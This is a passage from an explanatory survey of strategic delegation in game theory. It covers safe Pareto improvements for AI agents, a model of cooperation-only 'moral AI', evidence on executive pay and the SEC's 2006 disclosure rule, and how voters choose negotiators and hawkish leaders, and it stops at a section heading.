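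Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and seller in an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts. The sale happens only if both sign the same one. They think the buyer and seller will probably manage this if they can talk first.

But talking may not help if the players disagree about what would happen without an agreement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of two drivers playing chicken, who could toss a coin to decide who swerves. If each expects the other to swerve anyway, neither will want the coin toss. Even a driver who expects to lose has a reason to claim otherwise.

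Binding commitments can also be used for extortion. *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) describes a market where a supplier and a buyer would normally earn 10 each. The buyer commits to paying the supplier 2 whenever it produces a small amount, unless the supplier pays the buyer 3 now. If the supplier refuses, the extra 2 makes low production its best choice. The buyer then consumes less, and the supplier ends up with 6. The supplier therefore does better to pay the 3 and keep 7, which leaves the buyer with 13. An outsider could make a similar offer. But in the paper's simulations, players who learn by trial and error do not always reach the predicted outcome, and an outsider may then lose by making the offer.

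### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer define a safe Pareto improvement as a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however the agents would have played the original game. The principals can therefore agree to the change without predicting how their agents would have played.

In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each sends an agent who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to bring an army. If only one country is armed, it gains 5 and the other loses 5. Bringing an army is better whatever the other country does, so faithful agents always bring one. If both then demand the desert, each country loses 3 in the resulting war.

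Now suppose the countries tell their agents to leave the armies at home but treat a dispute over the desert as if it were still a war. The table lists the first country's payoff first.

| What the agents do | Payoffs the agents pursue | True payoffs with armies | True payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
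| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The agents pursue the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now have a harmless dispute instead. Otherwise the result is unchanged. In one equilibrium, each agent demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries do not need to know how often their agents would make demands to see that the new instructions leave neither of them worse off.

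This works only if the agents' payoffs are distorted. A dispute without armies is harmless, so an agent with its country's true payoffs would always demand the desert. Both countries would then get 1, which is less than the 2 a country gets when its agent wins the desert.

Each country must also make its instructions depend on the other giving the same ones, because a country that disarmed alone could lose 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer do this with programs like Tennenholtz's. They prove that every safe Pareto improvement can be a program equilibrium if the original game gives each player at least its threat point.

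The argument rests on two assumptions about the agents. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other agents do, and removing such options would not affect their choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that this can fail if the agents can make commitments of their own or play repeatedly. Second, the agents play two games in the same way if the payoffs have the same structure. Human agents may play differently if they know that nobody will die in the second game.

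A safe Pareto improvement could also rescue the sale in which the buyer's agent had a limit of 79 and the seller's agent a limit of 81. The principals could agree to trade at 80 if their agents fail to reach a deal, while the agents bargain as if failure still meant no sale. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds this kind of fallback into the agents' programs. But this would work only if the principals set the same limits as they would without the fallback. If they set the limits after agreeing on the fallback, each would have a reason to exaggerate more, because failure would no longer prevent the sale.

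Sometimes only one principal needs to change its agent's payoffs. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots choose projects and share a resource. The first robot gains by stealing, so the second guards the resource, which slows both down. The first owner can forbid stealing and change its robot's payoffs so that it still chooses between projects as before. The second robot then has no reason to guard. Whichever projects the robots choose, the first owner's payoff rises by 1 or 2 and the second's rises by 1.

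Safe Pareto improvements only remove waste. If one country's agent would have won the desert outright, the new instructions don't help the other country. Several improvements may also be available, and the principals may disagree about which is best. For example, the first country would prefer an agreement that gave it the desert whenever both agents demanded the land. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal can avoid this dispute by accepting whichever improvement the other side asks for, since the principal will usually still gain.

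Later work looks for safe Pareto improvements that use other kinds of commitment. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check after the game, such as not to take certain actions. Their 2026 paper also lets the players pay each other. In its version of chicken, the players get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, but the second player always does better by swerving.

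The players agree to choose on paper first, then take real actions and make payments that depend on the result. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3 of the 8, so they end up with 5 and 3. Similar arrangements move every payoff halfway towards 5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 4. The game on paper has the same structure as the original, and no result is worse for either player than it was in the original. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, payments made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common.

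### An AI that cannot defect

An agent can also make cooperation believable by being unable to do anything else. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a population in which people meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation and will cooperate if they expect the other person to. Nobody can tell which type another person is. Without AI, a conditional cooperator who meets a cooperator with probability p expects 6p from cooperating and 1 + 4p from defecting. Conditional cooperators therefore cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population.

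Now suppose everyone can choose between an ordinary AI agent, which can cooperate or defect, and a "moral AI", which can only cooperate. Everyone can see which kind the other person has. Conditional cooperators who meet a moral AI know that it will cooperate, so they cooperate too. The first conditional cooperator to adopt a moral AI gains 5 when she meets another conditional cooperator (6 instead of 1) and loses 1 when she meets a selfish person. She therefore benefits on average if conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population. Selfish people never adopt a moral AI, because they would lose the option to defect.

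Ao and Wu assume that the type with the higher material payoff, which excludes the extra 3, becomes more common over time. The table shows what their formulas imply as the share of conditional cooperators falls.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Of these, how many use moral AI | Their average material payoff | Selfish people's average material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
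| 25% | 40% | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

When 40% of people are conditional cooperators, both they and selfish people earn more than the 1 they would get without moral AI. But selfish people gain the most, because they get 5 whenever they meet a moral AI. They become more common, which makes a moral AI less useful because its user meets fewer people who will cooperate. Eventually nobody uses one and both types earn the same, so the share of conditional cooperators stops falling. Without moral AI, it would have stayed at 40%.

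A moral AI cooperates with everyone, so selfish people can exploit it. The flexible lawyers did not have this problem, because they fought anyone who was not committed to cooperating with them.

If moral AI is harder to recognize, it is less useful, and the erosion of conditional cooperation stops sooner. For example, if people can identify the other side's AI only half of the time, adoption ends when a third of the population are still conditional cooperators. Adoption goes further if moral AI occasionally lets its user defect, because the user still benefits from appearing committed and can sometimes exploit others. If the AI allows defection 10% of the time, adoption continues until the share of conditional cooperators falls to about 15.5%.

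Ao and Wu also consider what happens if people can refuse to deal after seeing the other person's AI. If either refuses, both get a fixed payoff between 0 and 3. In one equilibrium, everyone uses a moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who does not. Selfish people adopt it too, because otherwise nobody would deal with them. Everyone earns 3, so conditional cooperators no longer decline.

However, selfish people still earn more in other equilibria, and there is no equilibrium in which conditional cooperators earn more. If a refusal gives each side only 0.5, selfish people can have an advantage even when conditional cooperators make up as little as 8% of the population. At that level, nobody would use a moral AI if refusing were not an option. Whether conditional cooperators keep declining therefore depends on which equilibrium people settle on.

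## Evidence from companies and market experiments

Many companies pay their managers partly for sales, as models of quantity competition predict, but owners can have reasons for this unrelated to rivals. If a manager's extra effort raises yearly revenue by $1 million while fuel prices move costs up or down by $3 million, the effort is easier to see in revenue than in profit, and a revenue bonus doesn't expose the manager to changes in fuel prices. Other owners want growth, and firms that pursue new products and markets are more likely to pay executives for revenue.

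The accounting scholar Matthew Bloomfield acknowledges in *Compensation Disclosures and Strategic Commitment* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) that ordinary agency problems explain pay remarkably well, though not completely. The strategic explanation is more specific. It predicts that owners will reward sales if firms' choices are strategic substitutes and penalize sales if they are strategic complements. It also predicts that the distortion will be larger at firms big enough to influence their rivals and will depend on whether rivals can see the contract.

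### Comparing pay across industries

Chopin (1999), in *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, estimated how much firms in concentrated industries pay managers for profits and for sales. The estimates varied significantly between firms and did not confirm the theory, although most firms rewarded managers for higher profits. Kedia (2006) found more support for the theory. According to the summary in Potters and Yang (2019), *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, Kedia found that executive pay depended less on profits and more on sales in industries with strategic substitutes. Potters and Yang caution that pay may itself affect how firms in an industry compete.

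Other researchers have studied how managers' pay changes with rivals' performance. To reward effort, an owner should usually pay less when rivals do well. If a rise in the oil price raises every oil company's profits, a manager whose company only keeps up has probably been lucky. Price competition can give the owner a reason to do the opposite, because a manager who benefits from rivals' profits is more reluctant to undercut them.

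Aggarwal and Samwick (1999), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, found that executive pay rises with rivals' performance, and more so in more competitive industries. They report that earlier results were mixed. Pay rose with the industry's performance at banks and at Japanese firms, but in another study it rose with accounting profits and fell with stock returns.

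Rivals could not see most of these pay formulas at the time, so it is unclear how the formulas could have influenced rivals' behavior. Pay might also rise with rivals' performance because a good year for the industry brings executives better job offers elsewhere.

Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2016) offer another explanation in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*. They find that executives are rewarded more for rivals' performance, and less for their own firm's, when the same investors own more of the industry. They use a mutual fund trading scandal that changed who owned which firms as evidence that the link is causal. An investor with shares in two competitors gains when both do well, so a manager who cares about the rival's profit serves that investor's interests, and the objective is not distorted.

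Many firms instead reward CEOs when the firm's stock outperforms that of peer companies. Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans, in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer‐Harming Disclosures*, find that such firms routinely publish information that lowers their peers' stock prices. The disclosures tend to harm the peers whose losses would benefit the CEO most. Managers therefore seem to act on objectives that set them against rivals, although the finding does not show that owners chose those objectives to make rivals back down.

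### Pay for market share

Vroom (2006), in *Organizational Design and the Intensity of Rivalry*, notes that market share is one of the most common objectives for sales organizations. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, found the same objective in American companies' reports to shareholders. General Motors and Ford tied executives' bonuses partly to market share. The banks Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch listed market share among the factors they considered, and Merrill Lynch also stated that its pay programme served shareholder value.

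Ritz also shows why owners might prefer market share to sales as a target. In the quantity example, each owner earns 25 with honest managers and 18 with sales bonuses, and his model implies that each would earn about 19.7 with market-share bonuses. A manager paid for market share cuts output by only 0.41 units for each extra unit the rival produces, instead of 0.5, so the rival's owner gains less from an aggressive manager.

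Ritz argues that such incentives can explain the price war among American car makers. In June 2005, General Motors offered buyers discounts that averaged $7,032 per vehicle, compared with $4,022 at Toyota. But he calls his evidence selective, and the reports he quotes do not say how much weight the incentives gave to market share. All the firms he examined also tied managers' pay to the stock price, which would discourage managers from sacrificing profit.

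An ordinary agency problem could also explain these bonuses. In a recession every car maker sells fewer cars, but a company's market share need not fall, so market share may be a better measure of a manager's performance than sales.

Ritz's model also assumes that car makers' choices are strategic substitutes, which is uncertain. Bloomfield later classified American industries using three measures, and cars were among the industries with strategic complements on two of them.

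### The 2006 disclosure rule

American companies have long had to publish how much they pay their top executives. In 2006 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, also required them to explain how they set that pay, including the performance measures they use and the payouts for reaching targets. This addressed Katz's objection that the published amounts did not reveal the rules behind them. The SEC wanted to inform investors, not to change how firms compete.

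Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, used the rule as a natural experiment. He recorded whether the CEOs of 866 firms had a bonus tied to a revenue target from 2002 to 2009. In industries with strategic substitutes, about 15% of CEOs had one before the rule, at both larger and smaller firms. In 2006 the figure rose to 21% at firms with an above-median market share and was 14% at the others.

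The rule took effect in stages, so Bloomfield could compare firms that had to comply with firms that did not have to yet. Companies whose financial year ended in December had to comply for 2006, and most others had another year. Among larger firms in industries with substitutes, the share using revenue targets rose by about 10 percentage points in the first group in 2006 and did not change in the second. The second group's share rose by about 12 points in 2007.

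The table shows how much more the early group increased its use of revenue targets in 2006, after Bloomfield adjusted for fixed differences between firms. None of the estimates for industries with complements differs significantly from zero.

| How Bloomfield classified industries | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| How a firm's gain from extra sales varies with rivals' sales | 13.2 points | 2.3 points |
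| How much firms invest in plant and equipment | 11.0 points | 4.0 points |
| How similar the firms' products are | 10.2 points | −0.3 points |

Bonuses for earnings or cash flow did not follow this pattern, nor did the share of pay that depended on performance. That share would probably have changed if the rule had affected the ordinary agency problem.

The firms' behaviour also fits the theory. When a firm adopted revenue targets, its production costs rose by about 5% relative to its assets, which suggests that it produced more. When rivals' use of disclosed revenue targets was one standard deviation higher, a firm's production costs were about 2.6% lower, but only in industries with substitutes. Targets that rivals did not have to disclose had no such effect. Bloomfield treats these results as suggestive, because firms choose their own pay plans. The published version, *Compensation disclosures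 and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021), also reports lower profit margins, as one would expect if several owners distort their managers' objectives at once.

Some firms may have had revenue targets all along and only begun to report them. Ferri, Zheng and Zou (2017) describe a dramatic increase in the disclosure of performance targets after 2006. The staggered timing cannot rule out this explanation, because existing targets reported for the first time would appear in the same year as newly adopted ones. Bloomfield excluded reports that were too vague to classify, about 8% of the data. Better reporting also would not easily explain why revenue targets appeared mainly at large firms in industries with substitutes.

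The rule may not have made contracts fully binding either. Kim and Shin report in *Enhanced Compensation Disclosure and Ex Post Discretionary Adjustments of Realized Performance* that firms often adjust earnings per share after the fact when setting bonuses, and have done so more since 2006. A rival who knows this has less reason to trust a published target. However, their evidence is about earnings, and a board might treat revenue targets differently.

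Bloomfield's study is the best evidence that some owners distort managers' objectives to influence rivals. But even after the rule, about four in five large firms in industries with substitutes had no revenue target for the CEO. The correlations in his data imply that, over the whole period, about 24% of CEOs in industries with substitutes had revenue targets, compared with about 40% in industries with complements, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts. Strategy may therefore explain why some firms added revenue targets in 2006 and 2007, but most targets probably have other causes.

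### Owners who refuse the sales bonus

Laboratory experiments let researchers make contracts fully visible and decide how the firms compete. In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) had 72 students in Berlin play owners and managers in markets with two competing firms. The price was 60 minus the two firms' total output, and production cost nothing. In each of 15 "years", the owners chose between paying their managers for profit alone and adding a sales bonus. Everyone learned which contracts the owners had chosen, and each manager then chose one of four output levels.

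If managers play as the theory predicts, an owner does better by offering the bonus, whatever the other owner does. In one version of the experiment, the same two firms competed throughout, and managers chose quantities four times a year. In the other versions, firms faced a new rival every year, and managers chose quantities either four times a year or once a year.

| | Theory | Same rival, four choices | New rival, four choices | New rival, one choice |
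|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who chose the bonus | 100% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 26.7% |
| Output of a manager with the bonus, against one without | 28 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
| Output of a manager without the bonus, against one with it | 16 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |

In the version with a new rival each year and four choices, no owner chose the bonus in the last five years.

The owners had good reason to avoid the bonus. When only one manager had it, the other was predicted to compete less aggressively, but mostly did not. In markets where the same firms met throughout, an owner who alone offered the bonus earned 293 points on average, while two owners who both paid for profit earned about 420 each. Given how managers actually behaved, paying for profit was the better choice whatever the other owner did.

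A manager without the bonus could keep output high without losing much profit. If the aggressive firm produces 24.3, his most profitable output is about 18. Producing 23 instead lowers his firm's profit by about 8% and the aggressive firm's by about 29%. Huck and colleagues suggest that these managers disliked earning less than the other side. They add that the theory might predict behavior better if the firms had different costs, because earnings might then be more equal when only one manager has the bonus.

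Potters and Yang found more support for the theory in an experiment with 180 participants. Principals chose how much weight their agent would put on the other principal's earnings. With strategic substitutes, the equilibrium is to pay the agent 1.4 times the principal's own earnings minus 0.4 times the other's. Principals put an average weight of 1.38 on their own earnings, close to the predicted 1.4.

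With complements, the theory predicted that principals would put a weight of 0.6 on their own earnings and 0.4 on the other principal's. They put an average weight of 1.19 on their own, which made their agents more competitive instead of less. The agents were already more cooperative than predicted, so principals had little to gain from making them even more cooperative.

About 74% of choices with substitutes made the agent more competitive than the principal, but so did about 59% with complements. Much of the competitive distortion therefore did not depend on the type of game. The difference between the two rates, which reflects the strategic response, was statistically significant but modest.

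Potters and Yang also mention a 2016 experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues in which principals made agents more aggressive by cutting their pay when competitors' profits rose.

### Delegates who take the blame

Bargaining experiments show that a delegate can help a principal for reasons the theory does not cover. In Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment, for example, proposers gained from using a delegate who did not commit them to anything. One possible reason, which Huck and colleagues mention, is that refusing the offer would also have hurt the delegate.

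Responders may also blame the delegate instead of the principal. Potters and Yang cite an experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher in which principals avoided punishment for unfair offers by having a delegate make them. In another, by Hamman and colleagues, principals used delegates to make selfish choices without feeling responsible for them. An owner could gain in these ways even from an agent whose objective isn't distorted, but only if the other side cares about the delegate or holds it responsible.

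## Voters who elect tougher negotiators than themselves

Voters also choose agents when they elect representatives to bargain with other regions or countries. The election is the delegation stage, and the negotiation is the play stage. Economists usually treat each region as one principal, the median voter, who has equal numbers of voters on either side of her. In these models, the candidate she likes best beats any other.

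Elections suit strategic delegation better than private contracts do. Candidates campaign in public, so the other side can learn what they want, and voters usually cannot replace a representative before the next election.

### Two regions with one budget

In 2003, Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate published a model of regions that pay for local projects from a common budget. *Why Does Centralisation Fail to Internalise Policy Externalities?* (Dur and Roelfsema, 2002) restates and extends it. In the model, the two regions' representatives cooperate fully and choose the spending that maximizes what they see as their combined payoff.

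Suppose each region's median voter values g million spent on parks in her region at 100 × ln(g) million. Parks benefit only the region they are in, and each region pays half of all spending. Faithful representatives would spend 100 million in each region, because beyond that point an extra million brings less than a million in benefits. But the voter pays only half of what her own parks cost, so she wants 200 million. She can get it by electing someone who values parks twice as much as she does.

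The table shows how each median voter's payoff changes, in millions, compared with two faithful representatives. The first region comes first.

| | Second region elects a faithful representative | Second region elects a park lover |
|---|---|---|
| First region elects a faithful representative | 0, 0 | −50, +19 |
| First region elects a park lover | +19, −50 | −31, −31 |

If only one region elects a park lover, its voter gets parks worth 69 million more to her and pays 50 million more in tax. If both regions do, each voter still gains the 69 million but pays 100 million more in tax. Each voter does better by electing a park lover whatever the other region does, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. The regions could agree to send faithful representatives, but Dur and Roelfsema doubt that this would hold, because outsiders find it difficult to judge a representative's preferences in advance.

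Dur and Roelfsema add costs that regions cannot share, such as the harm that environmental rules do to local industry. If each region bears all its own costs, its voters want less spending at home and more in the other region, whose projects benefit them for free. They therefore elect someone who cares less about the projects than they do. The table shows how strongly the chosen representative values the projects, where 1 means as strongly as the median voter does.

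| Value of the other region's projects, relative to one's own | Representative if regions share all costs | Representative if each bears its own costs | Shared part of the costs that makes voters choose a faithful representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 25% | 1.36 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 50% | 1.11 | 0.83 | 67% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | Any |

This could explain why critics accuse the European Union of spending too much on farming and regional development, where members share the costs, and of doing too little about asylum and the environment, where many costs stay local. Members already share only part of some costs, since national governments must match the EU's regional development grants. Dur and Roelfsema cite DelRossi and Inman's finding that American legislators ask for fewer centrally funded projects when their own districts must pay part of the cost.

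### Climate treaties

*The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024) gives a simple model of countries that negotiate cuts in pollution. Suppose there are two countries, and each unit that either one cuts is worth 10 to each country. Cutting x units costs a country x²/2. Without a treaty, each country cuts 10 units, since any further unit would cost it more than 10, and each gets 150. Faithful representatives would also count the benefit to the other country and agree to cut 20 units each, which would give each country 200.

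Now suppose the median voter in the first country elects a politician who believes that each unit costs 10 more than it does. The treaty then requires only 10 units from the first country, but still 20 from the second.

| | Second country elects a faithful politician | Second country elects a reluctant one |
|---|---|---|
| First country elects a faithful politician | 200, 200 | 100, 250 |
| First country elects a reluctant one | 250, 100 | 150, 150 |

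The second country signs a treaty that gives it 100 because, if the talks failed, the reluctant politician would cut nothing and the second country would get only 50. It would have had 150 if both countries had faithful politicians and no treaty. Segendorff's nations also gained from reluctant agents by making a breakdown worse for the other side.

If both countries elect reluctant politicians, their treaty requires each to cut 10 units, the same amount they would have cut without one. Harstad shows that this happens with any number of members. Ten countries with faithful politicians would cut 100 units each and get 5,000 each. In equilibrium, they sign a treaty to cut 10 units each and get 950. Harstad acknowledges that this exact cancellation of the treaty's gains is specific to the model.

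Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, also find that voters have a reason to support candidates who are less green than they are. In the extreme case of global pollution, the elected politicians ignore the environment and the treaty achieves nothing. If voters know that governments cannot negotiate, they may elect greener politicians, which may reduce the damage from pollution and leave the median voter better off than with a treaty.

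In Dur and Roelfsema's model, by contrast, voters elect representatives who share their preferences when projects benefit both regions equally. A representative who cares little about such projects reduces the other region's spending as much as her own region's, which hurts her voters. Harstad's reluctant politician exaggerates only the costs at home, so the other country's cuts stay the same.

Spycher and Winkler find that the timing of the election matters too. If countries join a climate agreement before they choose their negotiators, strategic delegation cancels any benefit from designing a less ambitious treaty that more countries would join. If they choose the negotiators first and let them decide whether to join, the countries can reach the best outcome from the voters' point of view.

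### Ratification as bargaining strength

A negotiator can also gain bargaining power when someone at home must approve the deal. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains with foreign governments and must also satisfy people at home. Harstad formalizes this with a legislature that is more reluctant than the negotiator to approve a deal.

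Suppose the two countries in the climate example, both with faithful negotiators, are discussing a treaty to cut 40 units in total. They would normally agree on 20 each. But the first country's legislature must ratify the treaty, and the legislator with the deciding vote overestimates the cost of each unit. If the treaty fails, each country cuts 10 units.

| Legislator's overestimate of the cost per unit | Most the first country will ratify | Agreed cuts | Countries' payoffs |
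|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 | 20 and 20 | 200, 200 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 20 and 20 | 200, 200 |
| 10 | 18.3 | 18.3 and 21.7 | 233, 164 |
| 15 | 17.0 | No treaty | 150, 150 |

An overestimate of 5 makes no difference, because the legislature would still ratify an equal split. An overestimate of 10 helps the first country, because the second prefers cutting 21.7 units to having no treaty. At 15, the second country would have to cut 23 units but would accept at most 22.4, so the talks fail. They also fail if both countries' legislators overestimate by 10, since neither legislature would then ratify a cut of more than 18.3 units. Similarly, the house buyer whose board had authorised only $16,000 could get a lower price but risked losing the house.

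A country can sometimes choose how demanding ratification will be. The US Congress has at times agreed in advance to accept or reject a trade deal without amending it, a procedure known as fast track. According to Harstad, Conconi and colleagues interpret granting fast track as a choice of this kind.

Domestic constraints can weaken a negotiator who wants an ambitious treaty. Spycher's *Elections and Political Polarisation* models two governments that negotiate an environmental treaty with re-election in mind. Green governments must greatly moderate their aims to get the treaty ratified at home. Governments that care less about the environment face fewer constraints and can shift more of the cuts to the other country.

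### When voters want a more cooperative representative

In other situations, voters gain from a representative who is less aggressive than they are. In *The Politics of 1992* (1990, final version 1992), Persson and Tabellini study two countries that tax capital. When capital can move more easily between them, each country is tempted to lower its tax to attract investment. Voters respond by electing a different government, which offsets part of the fall in taxes. Harstad describes the new leaders as poorer people, who are less eager to cut taxes on capital.

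Tax rates here work like the prices in the example of price competition, so both countries can end up better off.

People can also elect or appoint someone unlike themselves to resist their own later temptations. Harstad compares this to Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 argument for independent central banks, in which Rogoff recommends a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

Suppose a government gains 4 units of benefit for each percentage point of inflation above what people expected, because firms temporarily hire more workers. It also loses half the square of the inflation rate. Whatever people expect, the government's best choice is 4% inflation, so people expect 4%. Nobody is surprised, and the government loses 8. A central banker who thinks inflation is twice as harmful would choose 2%. People would expect that too, and the government would lose only 2.

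The government gains through what the public expects and does not need to beat a rival. But, as with the stubborn agent in Schelling's game, the commitment fails if the government can overrule the banker at will.

The same reasoning applies to keeping a climate treaty. Suppose the treaty requires each country to cut emissions by 20 units. A faithful politician gains 50 by cutting only 10 while the other country cuts 20. A politician who thinks each unit costs 5 less than it does would expect to gain only 12.5 by breaking the treaty, and one who thinks it costs 10 less would expect to gain nothing. If other countries expect a reluctant politician to break the treaty, they may cut less themselves, and her voters will not benefit from her toughness. Voters who want a tough negotiator may therefore also want a greener politician to carry out the treaty.

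Requiring several parties' consent can also help here. If a country can leave a treaty only when both its greener and its less green parties agree, the greener party can block withdrawal. Harstad suggests that this may partly explain why democracies sign more treaties than other countries.

### How the voting rule changes the choice

When regions can compensate each other with money, their voters have a strong reason to elect reluctant representatives. Suppose several regions must agree unanimously on a project worth 30 to each. After the elections, they learn of an extra cost to each region, equally likely to be anywhere from −30 to 30. If the representatives approve the project, they pay each other so that all gain equally by their own estimates. A representative who sees little value in the project therefore gets money from the others.

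| Representatives | How much they undervalue the project | Chance that they approve it | Each region's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0 | 100% | 30 |
| Chosen by voters in 2 regions | 30 | 50% | 22.5 |
| Chosen by voters in 3 regions | 40 | 33% | 16.7 |
| Chosen by voters in 10 regions | 54 | 10% | 5.7 |

With more regions, each voter's choice has less effect on whether the project goes ahead, so she risks less by electing someone reluctant.

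If the regions cannot pay each other, a representative can only approve or reject the project, and voters do best by electing one who shares their preferences. But unanimity is then hard to reach when regions have different interests. If each of ten regions has an independent 75% chance of gaining from a project, all ten will gain only about 6% of the time.

*Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad 2008; journal version 2010) analyzes projects that need only majority approval. The members of the winning coalition share the gains and can tax the regions outside it. They choose partners who already like the project, because such partners need little or no compensation. A reluctant representative may get better terms inside the coalition but is less likely to be included.

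In a simplified version of the model, five regions each value a project at 30, and the coalition can tax each region outside it by up to 30. The table shows what one region gains if the other four send faithful representatives.

| Value that the region's representative puts on the project | All five must agree | Three of five are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 0 |
| 30 (faithful) | 30 | 30 on average |
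| 31 | 29.2 | 49.3 |

When all five representatives must agree, the reluctant one gets the most. When three are enough, a representative only slightly more enthusiastic than the others is sure of a place in the coalition, while a reluctant one is left out and taxed.

In Harstad's full model, voters also elect more reluctant representatives as the required majority grows. If the requirement is too high, the representatives reject worthwhile projects, and if it is too low, they approve wasteful ones. The best requirement lies in between and is higher when the coalition can tax outsiders heavily. If voters bargained for themselves, unanimity would be best, because a smaller majority ignores the losses of those outside it. Under the best rule for elected representatives, voters still choose people slightly less enthusiastic than themselves, and this reluctance offsets the majority's tendency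 to approve too much.

Voters have less reason to elect enthusiasts if coalitions form for reasons unrelated to the project. For example, if a stable government coalition votes together on every issue, a region cannot join it by electing someone who likes one project.

### Evidence from real negotiations

Harstad argues that the EU fits the theory. Many observers consider the Council of Ministers more attached to the status quo than the Parliament or the Commission. The Council usually requires unanimity or a large majority, while the other two decide by simple majority.

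This is weak evidence that voters choose strategically, because a body that needs near-unanimity will block more proposals even if all its members represent their voters faithfully. The ministers in the Council also belong to national governments, which voters elect mainly to run their own countries. Harstad points out that this gives voters a reason to avoid distorted representatives. A minister they choose for being tough on farm trade abroad will also make decisions about farming at home.

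According to Harstad's 2024 survey, Kleine and Minaudier found that governments are less likely to conclude an international agreement when national elections are near. Governments may worry about how voters will react, but the finding does not show whether those voters want a negotiator tougher than themselves or dislike the agreement.

A voter who elects a tough negotiator may just share the negotiator's views. To tell whether she is delegating strategically, researchers would have to compare the policy she wants with the one her candidate wants, and check whether the gap is larger for offices that involve bargaining. Harstad's model also predicts the direction of the gap, with the same voter choosing a more reluctant candidate for a body that needs unanimity than for one that decides by simple majority.

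## Hawkish leaders, threats and war

Leaders who walk away from bargaining over territory may go to war, whereas climate negotiators who walk away leave their countries without a treaty. Despite the risk of war, citizens can gain from a leader who is more willing to fight than they are.

Suppose a country's citizens value a border province at 10 and would lose 15 in a war to keep it. A leader who shared their values would give the province up, so a neighbour who knows this will take it. If the citizens choose a leader who values the province at 20, the neighbour expects a war. If the neighbour would lose more in that war than the province is worth to it, it stays away, and the citizens keep the province without fighting.

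### Leaders who get paid to keep the peace

A hawkish leader may also get other countries to pay for peace. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, measure a leader's bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of the losses. A faithful leader has a bias of 1. A dictator who keeps the plunder while others do the fighting has a bias above 1, and a politician who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

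The dictator's bias is a standard agency problem, but Jackson and Morelli also ask what bias an ordinary citizen would want in a leader.

In the main example, two countries each have a wealth of 100. A war costs each side 10, and the winner, equally likely to be either country, takes another 40 from the loser. The spoils cancel out on average, so each country expects to lose 10. But a leader with a bias of 2 counts gains twice, and sees an expected gain of 40 and an expected loss of 30, a net gain of 10. This leader will attack unless the other country pays at least 5, which the leader counts as 10. A faithful leader on the other side will pay, because 5 is less than the 10 that country expects to lose in a war.

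The table shows how each country's wealth changes, with the first country listed first.

| | Second country has a faithful leader | Second country has a hawk (bias of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| First country has a faithful leader | 0, 0 | −5, +5 |
| First country has a hawk (bias of 2) | +5, −5 | −10, −10 |

If both leaders are hawks, both want war and no payment can prevent it. Choosing a leader is thus a game of chicken, like choosing whether to exaggerate one's limit in bargaining.

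A stronger bias brings a larger payment. With a bias of 3 the leader demands 10, the most a faithful leader will pay, and any higher bias leads to war. The other country can protect itself with a mild hawk of its own. A leader with a bias of 1.25 would pay at most 5, so a rival whose leader has a bias of 3 would get a war instead of a payment. The formulas give a range of peaceful equilibria, including these:

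| Bias of the more hawkish leader | Bias of the other leader | Payment to the more hawkish side |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Jackson and Morelli prove that if neither side is certain to win, there is always a peaceful equilibrium in which at least one leader is biased towards war. Equilibria with war can also exist. In the example, if each country expects the other to choose a bias above 3, neither gains from choosing a moderate leader, because buying peace would cost more than fighting. Jackson and Morelli consider the equilibria with war less reasonable.

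### When a chosen hawk starts a war

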